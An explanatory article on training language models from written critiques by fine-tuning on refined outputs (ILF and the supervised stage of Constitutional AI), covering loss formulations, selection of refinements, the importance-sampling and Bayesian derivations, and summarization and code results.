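# Learning from written feedback by training on refined outputs

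## Written feedback and the places it can enter training

Training on refined outputs teaches a language model from written criticism. The model drafts a response to a task, and a person or a model writes a critique explaining what is wrong with the draft or how to improve it. A model then rewrites the draft using the critique, and developers train the original model on the rewritten version, called the refined output. Two well-known methods of this kind are Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) and the supervised stage of Constitutional AI (SL-CAI). *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested ILF on summaries of Reddit posts. In SL-CAI, which comes from the AI company Anthropic, the model criticises and revises its own answers under written principles.

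Both methods discard the critique before training. This seems odd at first in ILF, where the critique is the only text a person writes. Understanding the alternatives requires some background on how language models learn.

### Probabilities, targets and masks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole continuation $x$, given a prompt $c$, is the product of these numbers:

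$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_t p(x_t\mid c,x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a short continuation probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the continuation as a whole has probability 0.01.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and raises the probability it gives to chosen target texts. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, $-\log p(x\mid c)$. For the three tokens above, the loss is about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). If training lifts their probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, it falls to about 1.6. Every target token contributes its own term to the loss, but the loss doesn't depend on why a developer chose the target. A model therefore tends to write the kind of text it was fine-tuned on, whether that is good summaries or complaints about summaries.

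A training example usually also contains text that the model should read without learning to produce it. Developers handle this with loss masking, which leaves the tokens of that text out of the sum. Masking is one end of a scale. Scheurer and colleagues put a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on the prompt:

$$L=-\lambda\log p(c)-\log p(x\mid c)$$

At $\lambda=0$ the prompt is fully masked. They picked small values on development data: 0 for 100 training examples, 0.05 for 1,000 and 0.1 for 5,000. The choice hardly mattered at 1,000 examples, where perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 6.68 with a weight of 0.05 and 6.71 with a weight of 0. That result concerns the Reddit post, though. Whether to mask a critique is a separate question, because a critique contains a judgement about the very thing the model is supposed to get better at.

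### A post, a draft and a critique

We use the following invented example throughout. In a post $c$, a woman describes a year of quarrels with her boyfriend about money, mentions that she moved to her sister's last week, and asks whether to go back.

- The draft summary $x_0$: "My boyfriend and I keep fighting about money. Should I leave him?"
- The critique $f$: "It leaves out that she has already moved out."
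- The refined summary $x_1$: "I moved out after a year of fights with my boyfriend about money. Should I go back?"

The fault is typical. Scheurer and colleagues paid annotators to criticise 5,000 draft summaries, and 77% of the critiques concerned coverage, meaning how well the summary covered the important information in the post. Another 16% concerned accuracy. Real critiques can be much longer than the invented one. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) print a critique of a one-sentence summary about a boyfriend who may have lied about visiting an old flame. Its writer asked to remove the word "committed" and add several details, including that the visit came early in the relationship, that he had already denied it and that he had lied before. The rewrite the researchers selected removed the word and included all three facts.

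Comparisons and demonstrations are more familiar ways for people to supervise a model. In a comparison, an annotator sees two outputs and picks the better one, which gives at most one bit of information. Suppose the alternative to $x_0$ were "My boyfriend and I argue a lot about money and I don't know what to do." Neither summary mentions the move, so choosing between them could not reveal that the move matters. In a demonstration, the annotator ignores the draft and writes an ideal summary. It would include the move, but it would also contain twenty or so other words, and nothing would mark the move as the fact the model had missed.

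A critique identifies the fact missing from a particular draft. But because it isn't a summary, it can't serve directly as a target for supervised fine-tuning, as a demonstration can, so someone has to decide how to use it.

Critiques also take a fairly long time to write. On a development set of 200 posts, Scheurer and colleagues found that annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to make a comparison, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. A critique therefore took about three times as long as a comparison and only 13 seconds less than an ideal summary. The summaries were at most 48 tokens long, and the saving would presumably grow for outputs that take an hour to write and a few minutes to criticise. For short summaries, the case for critiques has to rest on what a model can learn from them.

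### Four ways to use the critique

Given $c$, $x_0$, $f$ and $x_1$, a developer can define several losses. They differ in which texts the model takes as input and which it learns to produce, and so in what someone must supply after training (at "test time").

The simplest choice is to train on the refined summary alone:

$$-\log p(x_1\mid c)$$

The model learns to produce "I moved out after a year of fights…" from the post. The draft and the critique help make a better target before training starts, but the model never receives them, so it needs only a post at test time. ILF and SL-CAI both use this loss.

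A developer can instead make the critique the target:

$$-\log p(f\mid c,x_0)$$

When the feedback itself is the training target, the model reads the post and the draft and learns to produce "It leaves out that she has already moved out." This removes the step of producing a refined summary. If the aim is a model that criticises summaries, it will be given a post and a draft at test time, just as in training. Usually, though, the aim is a model that writes better summaries. The user then supplies only the post and asks for a summary, which this loss never trained the model to write. Any improvement has to come from transfer, meaning that learning to spot an omitted fact must also make the model less likely to omit one. Critique fine-tuning, which trains a model on critiques of given answers, relies on this transfer.

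Both texts can be targets together:

$$-\log p(f,x_1\mid c,x_0)$$

The model reads the post and the draft, and learns to write the critique followed by the refined summary. At test time it still needs a draft, so some model has to write one first. When Scheurer and colleagues tried this loss, they took the test drafts from a separate model without this training. The output is also longer because it includes a critique that the user may not want to read.

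Finally, the critique can be input only. The relevant quantity is

$$p(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)$$

which is the probability of the refined summary for a model that has the post, the draft and the critique all in its prompt. This need not involve training. Scheurer and colleagues simply instructed a model to write a better summary that took the feedback into account, and pasted in the post, the draft and the critique. A developer can also fine-tune for it, with $-\log p(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)$ as the loss. Either way somebody must provide a critique at test time, for every new draft. That makes the arrangement a poor end product for most purposes, but a useful part of a larger procedure: the rewriting model can produce targets for a model that will later see only the post.

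The four expressions are more closely related than they look. By the ordinary rule for joint probabilities,

$$-\log p(f,x_1\mid c,x_0)=-\log p(f\mid c,x_0)-\log p(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)$$

Training on the critique and refined summary together is the same as training the model both to write the critique and to rewrite the summary given the critique. Masking the critique's tokens removes the first term, $-\log p(f\mid c,x_0)$, from the loss and leaves the second unchanged. Feedback modelling adds the same critique term to $-\log p(x_1\mid c)$ as an extra loss.

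### From predicting replies to imitating corrections

Predicting the feedback came first. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) gave a small neural network short stories and questions about them, such as where John is after he has moved to the bathroom. Each training example contained an answer, right or wrong, and a teacher's scripted reply to it. The network learned to pick the teacher's reply from a list of candidates, which is an early form of $-\log p(f\mid c,x_0)$. After training, Weston removed the layers that predicted replies and used the rest of the network to answer questions. The transfer worked because predicting whether the teacher will approve of "hallway" requires some idea of where John is. Without any reward signal, the network answered 98 to 100% of test questions correctly, even when only 1% of the answers in its training data had been right.

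Much of this seems to have depended on what the replies contained, since the teacher in that experiment supplied the correct answer after every mistake. When the teacher said only "right" or "wrong", accuracy from reply prediction fell to 93% with half of the answers in the training data right, 54% with a tenth right, and 30% with a hundredth right.

In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained the network in repeated rounds on replies to its own answers. Once it answered nearly everything correctly, it rarely received a negative reply and began predicting the same reply every time, a problem that had not shown up with fixed data. Accuracy over the third to sixth rounds went 100%, 30%, 100%, 29%. Either balancing the kinds of reply in the training data or having the network answer at random half the time fixed this. The researchers also replaced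 the scripted replies with free-form feedback from crowd workers on 10,000 answers to questions about films. Imitating 1,000 labelled answers gave 33.3% accuracy, predicting the workers' replies gave 35.8%, and doing both gave 43.1%, again without any numerical reward. The feedback produced this sizeable gain without being used as answers to imitate, though some of it contained answers.

The boundary between feedback and demonstration is even less clear in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019). When a classifier judged that the user was dissatisfied, the chatbot asked "What should I have said instead?" and was later trained to predict the user's response. The training input stopped just before the chatbot's bad turn, so the loss was closer to $-\log p(f\mid c)$, which does not condition on the draft. In a sample of 200 responses, 53% were lines the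 chatbot could have spoken word for word, and another 24.5% contained such a line. The chatbot was tested on picking the right reply from 20 candidates. Adding 60,000 responses to 20,000 ordinary training examples raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 37.8%, while adding them to 131,000 examples raised it from 44.7% to 45.8%. Since most of this feedback was effectively demonstration, these gains are weak evidence that models learn from criticism itself.

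All three systems chose among ready-made candidates, but Scheurer and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that generating text is a different task. By then, some language models were large enough to revise a draft in response to a critique when instructed to, and they proposed using this ability to turn each critique into a training target. They started from 100 human-written critiques and fine-tuned on the chosen rewrites. The loss was now computed on the corrected output instead of the feedback, and the critique itself was no longer part of the training data.

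This was not obviously the right trade, and later evidence bears on two questions. The first is whether models learn more from critiques or from the corrected outputs that critiques produce. In the running example, the refined summary gives the model direct practice at the task, but only a few of its tokens reflect the correction, and the loss weights them no more heavily than the rest. Nearly every token of the critique concerns the fault, but the model then has to apply what it learned about faults when it writes. The second question is whether a developer who already has good refined outputs should also include the critique text in the training loss. The critique might add a signal that the refined output lacks, or it might use up training on sentences that no user will ask the model to write.

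## From a critique to a training target

A critique can't be the target for a model that has to write summaries, so ILF uses it to produce a text that can. Scheurer and colleagues define the method as a loop over batches of inputs. For each input $c$ in a batch:

1. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, writes a draft $x_0$.
2. A person writes a critique $f$ of that draft.
3. A refinement model, $\pi_\psi$, reads $c$, $x_0$ and $f$ and writes $N$ different refined outputs.
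4. A scoring function $R$ gives each refined output a number. The highest-scoring one, $x_1^*$, joins the training set, paired with $c$.

At the end of the batch, supervised fine-tuning on the pairs $(c,x_1^*)$ updates $\pi_\theta$. The updated model then drafts outputs for the next batch, people criticise those drafts, and so on. ($\pi_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the same kind of probability as $p(x\mid c)$, with a subscript for the model that computes it.)

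The summary experiments used $N=5$ and, for the main results, a single pass through the loop. FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, wrote both the drafts and the refined summaries. OpenAI didn't let customers fine-tune FeedME, so the researchers departed from the definition and fine-tuned the plain GPT-3 model instead. The critiques therefore described FeedME's mistakes, which weakens the argument that critiques target the mistakes of the model being trained.

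The same group adapted the loop to programming in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024). They used short Python problems with unit tests, which are small checks that a program returns the right answers. In their example, a function should add up every other number in a list but adds up all of them. In the critique, a person explains the mistake and suggests taking the list in steps of two. In this version of the loop, people critique only drafts that fail the tests, and the score $R$ is 1 for a refined program that passes every test and 0 for one that doesn't.

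### The cost of the critiques

The annotators who criticised summaries had to name the most important shortcoming as briefly as they could. They reported that 92% of their critiques covered every important shortcoming. The critiques averaged 20 tokens and the ideal summaries that the same people wrote averaged 41, but the critiques took almost as long to write, presumably because most of the time was spent finding the fault.

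The recorded times probably understate how long it takes to write an ideal summary. One annotator did all the tasks for a given post, and the instructions put the ideal summary last. By then the annotator had read the post, compared two summaries of it and worked out what was wrong with a third. Someone who started with the ideal summary would need longer, so critiques may save more time than the measurements suggest.

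Programming examples cost far more: Chen and colleagues paid $23 for each one. Annotators took 27 minutes per example on average, though a tenth of the examples took 4 minutes or less. The researchers expected critiques to take less work than repairs, which can involve restructuring the program, reading documentation and testing. That seems likely, but the 27-minute average doesn't show it, because it covers writing both a critique and a repaired program.

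A critique also applies to only one draft, so every new training example in ILF requires a new critique. Developers who collect comparisons can instead train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an output, and use it to score as many new outputs as they want.

This matters most for the last part of the loop, where people have to criticise the updated model's drafts. Scheurer and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with 100 critiques per round. A model trained in two rounds won 53.2% of comparisons (standard error 1.9) against a model trained, also in two stages, on the same number of refined summaries from the first round alone. But the advantage disappeared against a simpler baseline, GPT-3 fine-tuned once on an equal number of first-round summaries. The two-round model won 49.4% of those comparisons, and a three-round model won 50.9%.

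They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-3 on the pooled refined summaries from the different rounds. With three rounds of data, this model won 55.6% of comparisons with the simpler baseline, but with two it won 48.9%. The researchers suspect that later rounds do produce better data and that training in stages makes the model forget what it learned earlier. They acknowledge that this would explain the three-round result but not the two-round one. Only one of these results against the baseline is clearly above 50%, so there is little evidence so far that repeating the loop is worth the extra critiques.

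### Whether models can follow a critique

ILF fails if the refinement model can't use the feedback it is given. To test whether models can, Scheurer and colleagues built an artificial task. They generated sentences containing up to ten insults from a fixed list of 25, along with the words "nice person", and told the model to remove between one and three specific insults and leave everything else alone. Given "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot" and the instruction to remove "jerk", the model should write "You are such a nice person and an idiot". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

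| Model size (parameters) | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| about 350 million | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| about 1 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

The researchers concluded that only the largest models, measured by parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), could use feedback. They used only these models for summaries.

However, the task was strict. In the example above, the target also drops the comma after "nice person", although the instruction said to change nothing else. A model that removed the insult but kept the comma would have scored zero. Even the largest model failed on more than 60% of sentences. The result is best read as a fact about GPT-3 in 2022 and 2023, when a prompt alone often couldn't get a language model to make a precise edit.

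A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much better at using critiques. Chen and colleagues tested CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on problems where it had failed all 30 attempts. When they prompted it with a failed program, a critique and one worked example, 2.0% of its refined programs passed the tests, compared with 0.4% when the critique was for a different program. So the model was using the critiques, but not very well. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy on 44 examples, each containing a failed program, a critique and a human repair. After that, 19% of its refined programs passed, and at least one of 30 attempts passed for 61% of the problems. That is a good success rate for a procedure that needs only one correct program per problem. The fine-tuned model did worse when critiques covered more bugs, and the annotators had deliberately picked failed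 programs that looked easy to fix, so harder repairs might well have needed a stronger model.

More recent small models can follow critiques from a prompt alone. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from fields including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. In the guided condition, a model answers, is told which requirements it missed, and tries again, giving up to five answers in all. The table gives the percentage of problems on which an answer met every requirement.

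| Model | First answer | After one critique | Fifth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 1.5B) | 0.5 | 10.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) | 2.7 | 26.0 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 15.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 45.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 81.7 | 98.4 |

The middle column is the closest to ILF, which revises each draft once. Larger models still do better, but a model with 7 billion parameters can now make substantial use of a critique, and going from 70 to 405 billion brought almost no improvement. These critiques are unusually easy to follow, though, because they list the same requirements that the grader checks next. A high score therefore means that a model can follow instructions.

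Critiques that withhold the solution are harder to use. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a teacher model commented on a student model's answers over several turns without giving away the solution (a check flagged leaks in only 0.3% of cases). The comments helped the Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5, and larger Gemini models tended to gain more, but final accuracy still left a lot of room for improvement. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. After reinforcement learning, which trains on scores instead of target texts, models still failed some problems on all four attempts. Critiques enabled them to solve some of these problems, even critiques that only stated whether the answer was right. Some of that gain may come from having another try.

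The summary critiques are at the easy end of this range. For example, the critique "It leaves out that she has already moved out" contains the missing fact, so the model only has to work it into a sentence.

### Choosing among the refined outputs

When ILF produces several refined outputs per draft, it has to pick one. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues generated 20 refined summaries for each draft and compared them with the critique using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept the summary whose list was closest to the critique's. This works if the critique resembles the summary it is meant to produce. For example, "It leaves out that she has already moved out" shares content with a summary that mentions the move, but "This is too vague" shares no content with any good summary.

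In 2023, the researchers asked a model instead. FeedME read the post, the draft, the critique and a refined summary, followed by a question about whether the new summary incorporated the feedback. The score compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers:

$$R(x_1\mid x_0,f,c)=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

Because small changes in wording can shift these probabilities, they averaged the score over five versions of the prompt.

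They compared this method with several others on 200 posts. Human judges ranked the summaries. A method's win rate is how often the summary it chose beat one picked at random from the same five refined summaries.

| How the method chooses | Uses the critique? | Win rate against random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the critique | Yes | 48.3% ± 3.0 |
| Yes-or-no question, five prompts averaged | Yes | 56.0% ± 3.0 |
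| GPT-3 reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons | No | 61.8% ± 2.9 |
| OPT reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons | No | 63.3% ± 2.7 |
| The longest summary | No | 65.0% ± 2.7 |

Similarity had worked in 2022, when two of the researchers wrote the critiques and focused on how to improve the summary, but it did no better than chance on the more varied critiques written by 31 hired annotators. The yes-or-no question did a little better than chance, with individual prompts ranging from 50.0% to 58.0%. Both methods that used the critique did worse than every method that didn't use it.

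Scheurer and colleagues set the length rule aside as specific to this task and selected all their training data with the yes-or-no question. That was sensible for a method meant for other tasks too, such as writing emails, where the longest of five candidates would be a poor choice to train on. The length rule may have worked here because longer summaries covered more of what mattered. The drafts averaged 29 tokens and the ideal summaries 41. Most critiques were about missing information, and adding a missing fact usually makes a summary longer, while a 48-token limit kept summaries from growing too long. But the judges may also have favoured longer summaries regardless of their content. The win rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

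Both explanations make the 56.0% win rate less impressive. A rule that uses neither the post nor the critique selected better summaries, so the win rate alone can't show that the model was checking for the correction. More direct evidence suggests that it was, at least to some extent. On 500 other posts, crowd workers judged whether a refined summary incorporated the critique's most important point. A random choice from the five did so 49.6% of the time, and the model's choice 57.4%. The longest summary might have done as well or better, but the researchers didn't report a figure for it.

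Length could also affect the training itself. If the chosen summaries are longer than the drafts, a model fine-tuned on them will learn to write longer summaries, and judges who prefer length will rate its summaries higher. Some of the benefit of training on refined outputs could then have little to do with the content of the critiques.

Using a model as the judge remains risky, even with newer models. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models acting as judges failed to prefer a valid response to a deliberately corrupted one. Code avoids much of this problem because unit tests can check whether a program works without a judge. But they don't check whether the program followed the critique, so a refined program can pass by solving the problem in an entirely different way.

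### Deriving the loss

Fine-tuning on the best refined output sounds like common sense, but Scheurer and colleagues also derive it from a more general aim. Suppose $R(x_1\mid c)$ measures how good an output $x_1$ is for the input $c$. They define an ideal distribution over outputs, in which better outputs are more probable:

$$p_c^*(x_1)\propto\exp(\beta R(x_1\mid c))$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant factor", which here makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours high-scoring texts. At $\beta=0$ every text is equally probable, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the texts with the highest scores.

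Training should bring the model close to this ideal. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_c^*,\pi_\theta)=\sum_{x_1}p_c^*(x_1)\log p_c^*(x_1)-\sum_{x_1}p_c^*(x_1)\log\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the model gives very little probability to texts that the ideal favours. Training can't affect the first sum, because $\pi_\theta$ doesn't appear in it. What remains is

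$$-\sum_{x_1}p_c^*(x_1)\log\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)$$

which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, averaged over outputs drawn from the ideal distribution.

Nobody can draw outputs from the ideal distribution, though. It covers every possible text, and computing its constant would mean scoring them all. The standard way round this is importance sampling: draw from some other distribution $q_c$, called the proposal, and correct for the difference with weights. Give each output the weight $w(x_1)=p_c^*(x_1)/q_c(x_1)$. The loss then equals a weighted average over outputs drawn from the proposal:

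$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim q_c}\big[-w(x_1)\log\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. So one can sample outputs from $q_c$ and multiply each one's loss by its weight. An output that the proposal produces too often gets a smaller weight, and one that it produces too rarely gets a larger weight. The method works for any proposal that covers the right texts, but it needs impractically many samples unless the proposal is already close to the ideal.

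This is where the critique comes in. The proposal in ILF is the whole process of drafting, criticising and rewriting:

$$q_c(x_1)=\sum_{x_0,f}\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)\;p(f\mid c,x_0)\;\pi_\psi(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)$$

The model writes a draft, a person criticises it, and the refinement model rewrites it. The resulting summary should be closer to the ideal than one the model writes unaided. In the derivation, the critique serves only to find good outputs. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the loss as supervised learning on the best refined outputs, which the feedback makes easier to obtain.

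The weights now pose a problem, because nobody can compute $q_c(x_1)$ either. It adds up over every draft the model could have written and every critique a person could have made of it. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that $q_c$ has the same value for all the sampled outputs, while Chen and colleagues assume more cautiously that it is "relatively constant". With $q_c$ out of the way, the weights depend only on the scores, and dividing by their total makes them add up to 1:

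$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta R_j)}$$

Suppose the refinement model writes three versions of the summary about the woman who moved out, and they score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 (invented scores).

| Refined summary | $R$ | Weight at $\beta=1$ | Weight at $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I moved out after a year of fights with my boyfriend about money. Should I go back?" | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
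| "My boyfriend and I keep fighting about money and I'm at my sister's. Should I leave him?" | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| "My boyfriend and I have been fighting about money for a year. Should I leave him?" | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.002 |

At $\beta=1$, more than half of the training signal would come from the two worse summaries, including one that ignores the critique. At $\beta=10$ they hardly count. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the best summary takes all the weight, and the loss becomes

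$$L(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta(x_1^*\mid c)$$

averaged over the inputs. (The 2023 paper omits the minus sign in its final formula, and the 2024 paper restores it.) This is the first of the losses available to a developer with a draft, a critique and a refined output, $-\log p(x_1\mid c)$, with $x_1$ now the best of $N$.

### How much the assumptions matter

The assumption of a constant proposal looks like the weakest step. The 2023 paper's justification is that good human feedback makes all the samples equally good. But $q_c$ measures how likely the process is to write a particular text, which can differ enormously between two equally good summaries. For example, if two 40-token summaries have typical token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the first is $(0.5/0.4)^{40}$, or about 7,500, times as probable as the second.

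Errors of that size would outweigh the scores at moderate values of $\beta$. Suppose the process is 7,500 times as likely to write the summary that scored 0.9 as the one that scored 0.6. Correct importance weights would then favour the worse summary by a factor of several hundred at $\beta=10$, to compensate for its rarity. The better summary would get the larger weight only once $\beta$ exceeded about 30.

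ILF takes $\beta$ to infinity, so its final loss doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption that the proposal $q_c$ is constant. A large enough $\beta$ outweighs any differences in the values of $q_c$, and the summary with the highest score takes all the weight.

Scheurer and colleagues contrast ILF with reinforcement learning, which they say searches for the single best way to behave, while ILF learns a distribution over many good outputs. Taking $\beta$ to infinity has the drawback of removing this variety from the ideal distribution, which then puts all its probability for each post on the top-scoring text. Any variety that remains comes from the sampling, since five random attempts at a summary will rarely include the best one possible.

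The small number of samples also limits what selection can do. When a scorer picks the best of five refinements, the chance that it selects a given text is at most five times the chance that the refinement model writes that text in one attempt. If the model fixes a fault in half of its attempts, the scorer will nearly always have a corrected version to choose. If the model fixes the fault only once in a thousand attempts, even a perfect scorer will find a corrected version for at most one draft in 200. The quality of the targets therefore depends mainly on how well the refinement model can follow critiques.

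The derivation also replaces one score with another. It starts with $R(x_1\mid c)$, the quality of a summary of a given post, and ends with $R(x_1\mid x_0,f,c)$, the model's answer to whether the summary incorporated the feedback. The researchers argue that a summary is just as good whatever draft it came from, and that quality is easier to judge with the draft and the critique available. But the model is asked about incorporation rather than quality, and a summary can incorporate a critique and still be bad. For example, "My boyfriend threw me out over money. Should I go back?" does mention that the woman has left, so a scorer might well answer yes, although in the post she moved out and nobody threw her out. Each critique covers only one shortcoming, so it doesn't help the scorer catch new mistakes that the rewrite introduces.

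### The Bayesian reading

An appendix to the 2023 paper reaches the same loss by another route. It introduces a variable $\mathcal I$ that equals 1 when an output is of high quality, and takes as its goal a high probability of $\mathcal I=1$ for each input:

$$\log p(\mathcal I=1\mid c)=\log\sum_{x_1}\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)\,p(\mathcal I=1\mid c,x_1)$$

The logarithm of a sum is awkward to maximise directly. For any distribution $q$ over outputs, though, it is at least as large as

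$$F(\theta,q)=\sum_{x_1}q(x_1\mid c)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)\,p(\mathcal I=1\mid c,x_1)}{q(x_1\mid c)}$$

Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical algorithm, raises this lower bound by alternating between two steps. The E-step holds the model fixed and improves $q$. The best possible $q$ is the distribution of outputs given that they are good, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the probability that the model writes an output times the probability that the output is good. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and trains the model to imitate it by supervised fine-tuning on samples from $q$. One pass through ILF's loop corresponds to one E-step, which produces better outputs through drafting, criticising, rewriting and scoring, and one M-step, which fine-tunes the model on those outputs. ILF is therefore a form of Bayesian inference, with the model's existing output distribution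 as the prior and the critiques and scores as the evidence.

In this version, the distribution that the model should imitate is

$$q(x_1\mid c)\propto\sum_{x_0,f}\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)\;p(f\mid c,x_0)\;\pi_\psi(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)\;\exp(R/\beta)$$

The appendix uses the previous version of the model for both drafting and rewriting. It also uses $\beta$ differently from the main text, which can confuse readers. The main text multiplies the score by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ favours the best output. The appendix divides the score by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ makes the scores matter less, and the best output's weight approaches one as $\beta$ goes to zero. With $\beta=10$ and the three scores from the example, the appendix's formula gives weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, while the main text's formula gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002.

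The more important difference is that the Bayesian target includes the refinement process. In the main derivation, the ideal distribution depends on the score alone. The yes-or-no score lies between 0 and 1, so at $\beta=10$ the best text is at most about 22,000 times as probable as the worst. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{200}$ possible texts of 48 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Taken literally, the ideal distribution would therefore consist almost entirely of gibberish. The Bayesian target avoids this because the refinement model practically never writes gibberish, so the scores only need to adjust the relative probabilities of the sensible texts it does write. This target also doesn't require assuming a constant proposal. ILF samples from the refinement process and weights by score, which targets exactly this distribution.

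The Bayesian version also shows how ILF resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to get high scores from a reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Earlier work had shown that RLHF with this penalty is also Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior. ILF in effect replaces that prior with the refinement model's output distribution given a critique.

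The Bayesian reading doesn't give ILF the guarantee of textbook EM, where each round leaves the objective at least as high as before because the E-step computes the best $q$ exactly. ILF's E-step relies on a human critic, a refinement model and a scorer, any of which can be wrong. According to the appendix, the refined outputs will be better than the drafts because the drafts are already reasonable, the feedback is informative, and the refinement model uses it. Those are empirical claims, and the disappointing results of repeated rounds suggest that they don't always lead to steady improvement.

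### What the final loss throws away

Each training example consists of a post and one refined summary. It leaves out the draft, so training can make the model less likely to write that draft again only indirectly, because raising the probability of one text leaves less for all the others. ILF also discards the other four refined summaries for each post. With 5,000 posts, that is 20,000 summaries, some of them probably nearly as good as the ones it keeps. ILF uses the scores only to choose which summary to keep, so one chosen with a score of 0.95 counts as much in training as one chosen with a score of 0.4.

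The critique is also dropped, so the refined summary, like a demonstration, doesn't show that the move was the missing fact. The model has to learn the general lesson, if there is one, from many examples whose summaries include this sort of fact.

Often the correction never reaches the training target. The procedure for summaries always keeps the best of the five, even if none of them incorporates the critique. If the training posts resembled the ones that crowd workers checked, where 57.4% of the chosen summaries incorporated the critique's main point, then more than 40% of the targets lacked the correction that an annotator had spent three minutes describing. The procedure for code is stricter, since a program that fails its tests never becomes a target. Chen and colleagues had critiques for 128 problems in the portion of their data meant for the final model, but the refinement model solved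 only 78 of them, so the critiques for the other 50 contributed nothing to training.

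## What training on refined outputs achieved on summaries and code

The first test of ILF, in 2022, was small. Scheurer and colleagues wrote critiques of 100 draft summaries and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the refined versions. They also ranked the results themselves, comparing the model's summaries of 100 new Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written.

| Model | Win rate against Reddit users (± standard error) |
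|---|---|
| GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 19.0% ± 3.9 |
| FeedME, which wrote the drafts | 35.0% ± 4.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 100 drafts | 44.0% ± 5.0 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 100 refined summaries | 51.0% ± 5.0 |

"Training Language Models with Language Feedback" concluded that 100 critiques had brought GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarization, though its true win rate against human-written summaries could be ten points higher or lower. Most of the improvement did not depend on the critiques. Fine-tuning on FeedME's uncorrected drafts raised GPT-3's win rate from 19% to 44%, and fine-tuning on the corrected versions raised it another 7 points, to 51%. GPT-3 seems mainly to have needed examples of what a summary should look like, which the uncorrected drafts already provided. When judges compared the two fine-tuned models directly, the one trained on refined summaries won 57.0% ± 5.0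 of the time, only 1.4 standard errors above chance.

### Five thousand critiques

The 2023 experiment was much larger. Scheurer and colleagues hired annotators to criticise 5,000 drafts and tested the resulting models on 698 posts. The annotators also wrote new reference summaries, which set a higher standard for the models because judges preferred them to the Reddit users' summaries 72.0% ± 3.2 of the time. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000.

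The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on the drafts, the refined summaries and the annotators' own summaries of the training posts. Judges then ranked the models' summaries of the test posts alongside human-written ones.

| Model | Win rate against annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5% ± 1.6 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 5,000 drafts | 27.3% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 5,000 human summaries | 28.9% ± 1.7 |
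| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 5,000 refined summaries | 31.3% ± 1.7 |

ILF's win rate is 20 points lower than in 2022, presumably in large part because it was compared with much better human summaries. In the table, it leads FeedME by 8.8 points. But the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, not FeedME, so FeedME's 22.5% isn't ILF's starting point. About half of the lead appears without any critiques, since GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's drafts already beats FeedME by 4.8 points. Training on refined summaries instead of drafts adds the other 4.0. If the win rates from these two kinds of training are independent, their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.7^2+1.7^2}\approx 2.4$ points, so the 4.0-point gain is about 1.7 standard errors, which is moderate evidence of a small improvement.

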